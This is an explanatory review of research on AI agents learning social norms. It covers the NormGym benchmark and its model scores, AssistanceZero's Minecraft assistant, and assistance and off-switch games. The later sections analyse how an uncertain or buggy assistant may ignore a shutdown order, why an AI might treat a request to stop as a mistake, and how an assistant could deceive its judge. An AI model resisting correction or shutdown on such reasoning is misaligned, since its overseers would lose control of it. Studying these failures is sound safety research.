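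Agents learned to avoid the poison only when eating it was taboo, because punishment follows the offence much sooner than illness does. They avoided it even better when a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues explain that chasing and punishing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a silly rule like this one gives everyone more practice. However, according to a 2021 manuscript of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the silly rule increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training.

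Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents work out the norm as well. Each agent saw a public record of who had punished whom and what the offender had been doing. It used this record to train a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent earned a bonus for punishing what the group punished.

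In one of their games, berries of three colours grew faster the more one colour dominated, so the agents did best by all planting the same colour. Half of them preferred red and half green. With the classifier, they agreed on a colour more often and collected more reward. But as in the orchard, they didn't always agree on something useful. In some runs they settled on blue, which none of them preferred, because a few chance plantings and punishments early on had set the pattern.

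An agent that learns from sanctions gets little evidence once everyone complies. Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze their classifier partway through training, possibly because it lost the ability to recognise offences that no longer happened. Oldenburg and Tan's learner gets its evidence from compliance, so it can learn from a community in which nobody ever breaks a rule. Current language models seem closer to the sanction learners, since *NormGym* (2026) found that they learn mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply.

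Oldenburg and Tan say that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than trial and error. Their learner took 300 steps in the orchard, against roughly 450 million for Vinitsky and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. The trial-and-error agents started with raw images and had to learn to move, find food, aim punishments and comply with norms. The learner in the orchard could see everything, already had a good world model, and was built to obey any norm it believed was in force. It only had to find out which of 68 rules were in force, and the real ones were on the list. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same task, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the Bayesian update and how much from these advantages.

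Learning this quickly also takes a lot of computation, because to interpret a neighbour's step, the learner has to plan what that neighbour would have done under each candidate rule. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge this and suggest combining the methods, for instance by training a network to propose likely norms so that the Bayesian learner has fewer to check. A language model could also propose candidates, which might help with rules that researchers didn't think to include.

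### Can a reward function hold a norm?

Critics of inverse reinforcement learning, including Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz in 2017, have argued that inferring rewards is the wrong way to learn norms because a reward function can't represent them. In the orchard, for example, an ordinary reward function scores one step at a time, but whether a cleaner has broken the duty to clean within 20 steps depends on when the river became dirty and on everything she has done since. Inferring rewards can also obscure whom the rule applies to, because an agent that thinks one cleaner cleans because she enjoys it won't expect the next cleaner to do the same.

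Norm-augmented Markov games address both points by having the agent infer norms. Norms are functions of a whole history, so they can include deadlines. They are also shared, so the learner expects the next cleaner to have the same duty. Much of the criticism is therefore right, since ordinary reward inference isn't enough, but inverse planning still works once the hypotheses include norms.

The reply is less complete for norms that people refuse to trade against other things. In the orchard, a norm is a penalty, so an agent will break it for enough apples. Oldenburg and Tan also point out that people consider a rule's purpose when deciding whether an exception is reasonable. Their agents can't do that, because their representation of a rule doesn't include its purpose.

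### Common behaviour and approved behaviour

A more serious objection, in my view of the evidence's own terms, is that what people commonly do isn't always what they approve of.

Most drivers on a road may exceed the speed limit and still think that people shouldn't. Tan and Ong leave such common behavior out of their model, and treat the step from what is common to what is required as a separate research question. Oldenburg and Tan almost erase the distinction, because their learner's prior is about which rules the whole group follows nearly all the time. The false rule about walking beside a dirty river comes from mistaking what is common for what is required.

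Their method has a partial safeguard. A habit that benefits people, such as taking the shortest path to an apple, is not evidence for a norm, because a planner would do the same without one. The learner's belief in a norm rises only when people give up some benefit. A behaviour's frequency is also some guide to whether people approve of it, since according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the behaviours that adults approve of in their comments tend to be more common.

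Neither reply helps where people often break a rule that they still believe in. On a street where most people drop litter, the learner from the orchard would conclude that littering is allowed. Tan and Ong's participants also took account of objections, becoming more confident in the norm when an onlooker objected. Oldenburg and Tan note that their framework could treat sanctions as evidence in the same way, but their experiments contain none, so the learner cannot tell when people disapprove of what they themselves do.

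## Testing current language models in communities with hidden rules

*NormGym*, a test for language models, adds sanctions, which the orchard lacked. A newcomer enters a simulated café with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. The other customers follow a rule that nobody explains to the newcomer, and a red X appears for one time step on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer has to work out the rule from these marks and what the others do.

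The researchers are testing what they call *normative competence*. An agent with this ability notices sanctions, works out which behaviour led to them, and adjusts both its own behaviour and what it sanctions in others. The newcomer in NormGym can only walk or wait, so the test covers complying with a norm but not enforcing it.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

All 50 norms are silly rules, made up for the test. If the café had a sensible rule, a language model might already have learned it from its training text, so a good score would not show that it had learned anything from the other customers. General knowledge still helps a little. It lets a model predict a queue at the counter, for example, but not that the queue starts two squares to the right.

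| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access (where an agent may go) | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure (how or when it may act) | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination (how agents queue) | 16 | The queue goes two squares right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation (who gets a shared resource) | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

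Forbidden moves remain physically possible in NormGym. The wrong door opens and the newcomer completes its errand, so only the sanction shows that the community objects. If the door were locked, the newcomer could discover the rule the way it discovers walls, by trying to walk through.

Formally, the newcomer can see the state s, which includes the floor plan and everyone's position, but not the norm n, which stays the same throughout. For each agent's move, w is 1 if the norm permits the move and 0 if it doesn't. The public sanction is

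ω = 1 − w

and the newcomer's reward at each step is

R = R(task) − 20ω

The task reward is 10 points for each of the errand's two parts, minus 0.1 per step and 5 for walking into someone. A single rule violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. This loss always exceeds what a forbidden shortcut can save, which is at most 10 points because a test lasts at most 100 steps.

### Learning and testing

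The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café with five to nine other agents. Most are programs that know the norm and take it into account when planning. At least one ignores it, so there are violations to observe. When the newcomer completes its errand and leaves, another enters with the same memories. At every step, the language model receives a picture of the café and a text description, chooses a move, and writes down its current belief about the norm with a confidence between 0 and 1.

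The researchers then freeze the last belief and test the model on new errands, three in the same café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank. With 50 norms, that makes 300 test episodes. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model can't comply by accident. A model passes an episode only if it completes both parts of the errand without a violation, which the researchers call joint success. Violations during the 200 learning steps don't count, so a newcomer could break rules on purpose to see what happens.

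### Scores

The table gives joint success in per cent, first in the familiar café and then in new places.

| Who was tested | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 / 69 | 48 / 55 | 67 / 54 | 30 / 24 | 55 / 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 / 44 | 45 / 58 | 21 / 29 | 48 / 36 | 44 / 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 / 36 | 0 / 0 | 38 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 24 / 17 |
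| Ministral 3 8B | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
| Trial-and-error network | 44 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 2 |
| Best person for each norm | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 88 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 88 / 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 92 / 83 | 85 / 88 | 91 / 89 |
| Planner that knows the norm | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

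Claude Opus 5 did best, at 55.3% in the familiar café. It had little trouble with the errands themselves, completing 95.7% of the goals. Ministral was the best of four small open models, two of which never passed an episode.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Most of its failures therefore came from not learning the rule, and it lost only about nine points by not following a rule it knew. Scores fell only slightly in new places, so most of what the stronger models learned carried over.

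Each model had one learning run per norm, and all tests of that norm used the belief from that run. The 150 café tests are therefore closer to 50 independent results than to 150, and the 11-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be partly luck. The scores for single families are based on even fewer norms.

The trial-and-error network had a million steps of practice on each norm, compared with 200 for the language models. It learned some of the access norms in the café but showed almost none of this learning in other settings. It also seems to have learned from the penalties to stand still. It waited on 55% of its steps and never moved in a fifth of the café tests. When the researchers removed the penalties, it completed 98% of its goals but passed only 9% of the tests.

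The human score of 88% shows that the test is solvable, but not how well people usually do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, and the researchers kept the best result for each norm. The score reflects the best of about four attempts per norm, so comparing it with a model's average would exaggerate the human advantage.

### Ignoring 173 pieces of evidence

By step 40 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had wrongly inferred that nobody may move within six squares of someone in a shirt of a different colour. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none received a red X. The model didn't drop the rule until step 96, when one of its own moves was penalised.

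Because sanctions in NormGym are automatic, an observer using Bayes' rule would have rejected the belief after the first of these moves. Even if an observer was 99% sure of the rule and thought that one violation in ten goes unpunished, its confidence would fall to 9% after three such moves. The other agents' behaviour is especially important because a newcomer that obeys a false prohibition, like the game-playing agent that had been warned to avoid harmless squares, never tests it.

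Across the runs, the models' stated beliefs moved closer to the true norm most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after others complied. The stronger models made most of this improvement in the first 50 steps. After that, their beliefs changed little, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' behaviour and their own violations.

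Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Agents would make most compliant moves without the norm too, so even an ideal learner would usually learn little from one. But a sanction is just as informative when another agent receives it, provided the observer saw what that agent did.

The test also makes the model's own sanctions easier to notice and remember than other agents' sanctions. When the model breaks the norm, its prompt reports the sanction in text. Its memory keeps the last ten steps, and up to five older steps on which it was sanctioned. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red X in the picture for that step. The memory records where the other agents stood but not which of them received an X, unless the model mentioned it in its own reasoning. The models may therefore have missed or forgotten some of the evidence from other agents' sanctions. A fairer comparison would describe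 everyone's sanctions in the same words, but *NormGym* doesn't include one. The difference in presentation can't fully explain the 173 moves, because the absence of any X was visible throughout, but it makes the finding weaker evidence about how language models reason.

### Too many rules

A final belief can also contain the right norm alongside wrong ones. In a café where the queue bends to the left, Claude Opus 5 correctly learned to join at the back, wait for the square ahead to clear, and move up. But it also wrongly believed that customers had to take a particular route to the exit and keep out of areas around the queue, the doorways and a display.

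Across all 50 norms, 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs were unfounded, and another 29% repeated the instructions. The learner in the orchard also ended up with more false rules than real ones. In both cases the extra rules may do little visible damage, because an agent can avoid a few harmless squares and still finish its errand. They would matter more if a care home robot wrongly concluded that it must keep out of a corridor.

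These figures depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified the rules and scored how close each belief was to the true norm, although it was also one of the models tested. Thirty people checked a sample of those scores and agreed with 70% of them, but they saw each score and the reasons for it first, which may have influenced them.

### The missing Bayesian learner

*NormGym* cites Oldenburg and Tan's work, but its baselines don't include their learner or any other explicit Bayesian learner. So we can't say whether such a learner would beat the language models on the same evidence.

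Nine of the 50 norms are about doors. Three require everyone to use the same door, three forbid one door, and three assign a door to each shirt colour. Suppose a learner knows that one of these nine is in force and considers only whether each exit leads to a sanction.

| What the learner sees | Norms that remain possible |
|---|---|
| An orange shirt leaves by the left door, no sanction | Everyone left; bottom door forbidden; right door forbidden; orange left, green bottom, blue right |
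| A green shirt leaves by the bottom door, red X | Everyone left; bottom door forbidden |
| A blue shirt leaves by the right door, no sanction | Bottom door forbidden |

Observing three exits is enough, and the learner didn't have to break any rule. Two of the three show somebody complying, which is the kind of evidence the language models hardly used. Since only one norm is in force at a time, the learner can also compare all the possible norms at once. This avoids the duplicate rules that the orchard learner picked up by updating each norm separately.

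The comparison would have to be set up carefully, because a learner with the list of 50 norms has a large advantage over a language model that has to think of the rule itself. But it would show how much can be inferred from the 200 steps. Even the best human performances reached only 67% on allocation norms, and it isn't clear whether those norms are hard to infer or whether some runs didn't contain enough evidence.

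### What training changed

The researchers also tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise. The model had to pick the norm from a list after reading a record of events, choose a permitted action, judge whether another agent's move would break the norm, or do a mix of the last two.

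The model got much better at the exercises, even with norms it hadn't trained on. For example, its accuracy rose from 17% to 47% at picking the norm from a list, and from 53% to 80% at judging moves. Very little of this improvement carried over to the full test. Joint success was 0% before training and at most 4% after training on any single exercise. The mixed exercise did best at 13.7%, but that is only seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. The model's beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did.

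Gathering the evidence, forming a belief and acting on it over 200 steps evidently takes more than the ability to judge a move from a prepared record. The model is very small, though, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't train a larger one, so these results don't show whether similar training would work better on a model like Opus 5.

### Copying everything

A newcomer could do well in the café just by imitating the regulars. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, the researchers took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors. In one of those two, it mistook the pauses for rules about queueing and giving way.

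Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying. They placed a newcomer in a small group of language models that discuss exam questions. The group follows an arbitrary writing rule, such as including a lightning symbol or replacing "and" with "drendal". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response", and the newcomer loses the benefit of their reasoning.

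A newcomer that had only a memory of past discussions hardly ever learned the rule, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need a separate component for norms. But this newcomer's instructions only tell it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation, and never mention that there might be a rule. The instructions for three of the four components that Wynn and colleagues added do mention a norm, and this hint may explain some of their advantage. The fourth component's instructions don't mention a norm, but they tell it to match the way the group communicates, which is also a hint.

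Each component used a second language model to rewrite the newcomer's message before the group saw it. The simplest version made the message resemble the group's earlier ones. It followed the rule about 61% of the time and did better on average than versions that first tried to state the rule. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual group members their own habits, which nobody enforced. Versions that followed the real rule more often also copied more of these habits. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning symbol, and the component concluded that every message also needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

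It should be possible to tell habits from rules here, because members who don't share a habit still get answers. As before, the evidence is that other agents go unpunished. Comparing the newcomer's rejected messages with the group's accepted ones reduced the copying somewhat but didn't stop it.

Wynn and colleagues next limited messages to 200 words and added habits, such as opening with a sonnet, that would leave a newcomer less room to answer if it copied them. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. With the strongest component model, Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the rule each fell by more than half, apparently because it kept copying the habits and ran out of room.

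The two results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than those that did most of the copying, and the café test used only norms it had already mastered. A red X is also easier to interpret than silence, so the café results probably overstate how well models would do in communities where disapproval is harder to see.

### When the others can talk

The other agents in the café never explain themselves, but *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) studied groups of language models that could discuss what to do. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each agent had 10 tokens per round and could pay some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% and was then split equally among the group. A token paid into the fund therefore returned only 0.4 tokens to the agent that paid it, but 1.6 to the group as a whole.

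After each round, the agents privately reported what contribution they thought was typical and what contribution they thought was acceptable. Their next contributions tended to move towards both figures, and slightly more towards the acceptable one. In three of the four models, knowing what an agent thinks others approve of seems to help predict its next contribution, even when we already know what it thinks they do. The learner in the orchard couldn't make this distinction between approval and behaviour. However, the questions may have created some of this pattern, because the agents saw their own earlier reports before choosing again, and asking for the reports raised contributions in all four models.

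Discussion raised the contributions of agents that gave less than their group much more than the risk of exclusion did. If an agent was one token below the others, the chance to discuss added about 0.39 tokens to its next contribution. Letting agents choose their partners, so that low contributors risked being left out, added only about 0.07. This suggests that language models can learn from others who state their expectations, even if they learn little from watching. But Muralidharan and colleagues used small, older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and their agents were settling on a contribution together rather than discovering an existing rule.

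Group chats offer a more natural setting for the same kind of test. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) uses scripted participants who follow an unstated norm, give the model opportunities to break it, and sanction the model when it does. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) shows the model a conversation in which the others demonstrate a norm, then has it reply. In *LoSoNA*, the model has to learn from what others do, the skill that seemed weakest in the café.

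Norms are harder to infer in real communities than in any NormGym café, because they change, several apply at once, and people often let a violation pass or show their disapproval much later. But the models tested are no longer the newest, so the 55.3% figure may understate what current models can do.

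## An assistant that works out what a person is building in Minecraft

The newcomer to the café had its own errand and only had to avoid breaking the other customers' rule, but an assistant has to help with somebody else's errand, often before it knows what that person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the program can't, so it has to infer the plan from her blocks while placing its own.

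### The assistance game

An assistant could infer a person's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, but it shouldn't adopt that function as its own. A robot that did so after watching the commuter would try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses much the same example, and proposes giving the robot one fixed objective, to get the person what she wants, and letting it learn what that is.

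The result is an *assistance game*, a Markov game in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants, such as a particular house. She knows θ from the start, but the assistant has only a prior, which it updates as it watches her. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

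The assistant in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* didn't know the person's goal either, but Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) treated the person as part of the environment. She followed a fixed policy regardless of what the assistant might learn from it. In the 2016 version, she is also a player, so she has a reason to teach the assistant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She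 loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

By the same arithmetic, one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was working alone, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5.

These games are hard to solve because the person's best action depends on what the assistant will infer from it, and that inference depends on how she chooses her actions. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that even when the person follows a fixed policy and every action has a predictable result, the assistant's problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions.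 In the larger games they could then solve, the person's best strategy included teaching. But before AssistanceZero, researchers had only solved games with fewer than 20 possible goals.

### Why an uncertain assistant accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an assistant of this kind would let a person switch it off. The assistant is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the switch. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least as much as either alternative is worth, because she stops the harmful actions and allows the rest.

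As an invented example, suppose the assistant thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, while waiting is worth 7. The assistant therefore has a good reason to leave the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value obedience.

If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e. This is better than acting at once as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. This limit drops quickly as the assistant becomes more confident.

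| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that the assistant's incentive to wait falls to zero as its uncertainty does, and that an assistant that is certain will defer only to a perfectly rational person. They don't think this is always a flaw. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, though the car then needs to be right about where it is going.

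### Building almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The players can move, wait, and place or break blocks within reach. The goals are houses from an earlier dataset of people's Minecraft buildings, and the researchers set some of these houses aside for testing.

There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant can't keep a weight for each one, as programs did for the three gems. But houses have a lot in common. Once the person has outlined the walls, for example, the assistant can dig out the foundation without knowing anything about the roof.

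The reward for each step is the reduction in the number of blocks that the players still have to place or break. A correct action has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one has a reward of −1. (The published formula has the sign reversed, but the text makes the intended sign clear.) If a block is right with probability p, the expected reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the assistant should place it only if p is above one half.

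The researchers first used PPO, a standard model-free method, to train the assistant with a simulated person. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to build almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

An untrained assistant places blocks mostly at random, and most of them are wrong, so it first learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. To do better, it has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward is noisy because it is shared and so also depends on the person's actions, because a sensible guess can still be wrong, and because a game can last 1,500 steps.

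Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself hardly helped. With this change and an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, the assistant trained with PPO built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that the changed reward no longer makes this an assistance game, since the assistant could gain by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

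### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. Its neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

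- the *policy*, which suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- the *value*, an estimate of the total reward from this point on;
- the *goal*, which gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- the *next human action*, which gives the probability of each thing the person might do.

The goal output does the job of a posterior, but the network doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It learns from practice games in which the training program knows the plan, much as ToMnet learned to predict simulated agents. The assistant then uses all four outputs in a tree search:

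1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those with a high estimated value or a high policy probability that the search hasn't tried often.
2. Draw an action for the person from the network's predictions, and work out the next state from the rules of the game.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal output.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it hasn't visited. Take the value output there, add the rewards collected on the way, and use the total to update the estimates for the actions that led there.

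During training, the assistant runs 100 of these simulations per move and tends to choose the action it tried most often. Training then moves the network's policy towards the search's choices and its other outputs towards what happened. An extra penalty slows changes in the goal output, which otherwise overfit to the most recent houses.

If the goal output gives stone a probability of 80% at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.6 on average. At 30% it is worth −0.4, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's next blocks make the plan clearer. The assistant handles corrections in a similar way. In one game, it built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

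The researchers tested each assistant in 1,000 games on new houses with a simulated person who imitates recorded players. In the table, the person's actions are the blocks she placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
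| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The search seems to matter because it gives the network better examples to learn from. The last row shows that AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from more computation during the game. Memory is also essential. In a separate test, a version without it contributed nothing, presumably because it couldn't use the order in which the person had built things.

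### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant that does well with a simulated person can still be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior with recordings of real players. Five people built 18 houses in total, and in half of the recordings an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

Two of the models only maximise reward, and one of these approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three use behaviour cloning to copy people who built alone, people who had help, or both. The other three use a method called piKL, which combines copying with planning. They search for actions that bring the house closer to completion, but favour those that a behaviour-cloned model would choose.

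The table shows one model of each kind, plus the second reward-maximiser. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on recordings of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO, roughly Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
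| Copying | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Copying and planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The models that copied people predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they fell far behind people when building. The models that combined copying with planning predicted almost as well and built at roughly the same pace as people.

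The Boltzmann-like model had an error of 12.23. A model that gave all 20,000 or so possible actions the same probability would score about 9.9, if the figures use natural logarithms as is usual. The Boltzmann-like model therefore did worse than random guessing, because it gave very high probability to actions that people didn't take. Adding more randomness would have reduced the error. The researchers tuned the balance between copying and planning in piKL, but list only one level of randomness for the Boltzmann-like model. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against assuming that people are nearly optimal, but it doesn't show how well the Boltzmann rule would do with a β fitted to these players.

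Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximisers did worst. The choice of human model therefore affects both prediction accuracy and how well the assistant helps.

Deliberate teaching by the person is part of the theory but is largely missing from this set-up. When the piKL model plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it never places a block in order to teach. Any teaching has to come from habits in the recordings. AssistanceZero finds a good response to a fixed human model, but the office-supplies example also requires the person to adapt to the assistant.

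### Sixteen people and three assistants

For comparison, the researchers built a second assistant roughly the way companies build language models. It first learned to predict the next action in 10,000 simulated games with the plan removed, as a language model learns to predict text. It then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. When a piKL model played the person being helped, this assistant reduced that person's actions from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

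Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. For the other four, they built alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player, in random order. The researchers balanced the order across participants because people were likely to improve with practice. Participants weren't told which assistant they had.

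Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. The 90% intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these ratings. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people, at least in a small group. The lead over imitation is less informative because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recordings of one expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero had about 8 million steps of practice, judging by its published settings. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of the recordings, but companies that train language models have far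 more examples of good help.

The participants could also see an exact plan of the house. People who ask for help often have only a rough idea of what they want, and may change their minds as the building takes shape. The game doesn't allow for this, because θ stays fixed throughout.

### From blocks to conversations

Companies usually finish training a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which the model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a rater can be fooled, and that training on single answers gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with this method, partly because it is hard to rate a single action in Minecraft, such as a step to the left.

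They propose training language models with an assistance game instead. Each chat message would be an action, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, so a bug would lower the reward even if the user missed it.

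In the 2025 paper this is only a proposal. It would remove the human rater but make the result depend on the simulated user and the judge. The Minecraft experiments show how much harm a poor simulated user can do, and an assistant that can fool the judge would still have a reason to deceive.

### Confidently wrong

A system is *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even when it has an incentive to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition from Soares and colleagues. The off-switch argument suggests that an assistant will be corrigible if it is unsure what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make the argument fail.

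In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A working robot listens to her and avoids the loss. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Because both are more than 1, it chooses the risky action whatever she tells it, even though it is still uncertain about θ and still learns from her.

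Even if she gives the best possible advice, the expected result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the order. If the robot is hard-wired to obey, she can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within an assistance game.

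In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot follows the person's instructions for a while, and acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted those instructions well. Carey replies that some faulty models would pass. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, it may predict the person's instructions perfectly and then always carry out the bad action.

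Helpers in the game with keys and gems had a milder form of the problem. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), one helper took the action with the lowest expected cost over all the likely goals. When two gems were both likely, it kept both within reach. But averaging over goals works only if the program gives the right goal enough weight, and the helper failed in the one problem of this game where the program inferred the goal inaccurately. A cruder helper that picked a goal at random from the posterior sometimes succeeded there.

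In Minecraft, the person can break a wrong block and carry on, so a confident mistake by the assistant does little harm. The participants' good experience with corrections is therefore weak evidence about an assistant whose mistakes are irreversible.

### An assistant with nothing left to learn

Another objection, called *fully updated deference*, applies even if the code has no errors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

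Suppose people tell an assistant to let them switch it off because they know something about their own wishes that it doesn't. The assistant could accept this and still think it better to keep watching them until it has learned what they know. After that, it would gain nothing by waiting for their approval, as in the bottom row of the off-switch table.

Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they like. But if they ask it to stop making paperclips, none of its hypotheses can explain the request, so it may well treat the request as a mistake.

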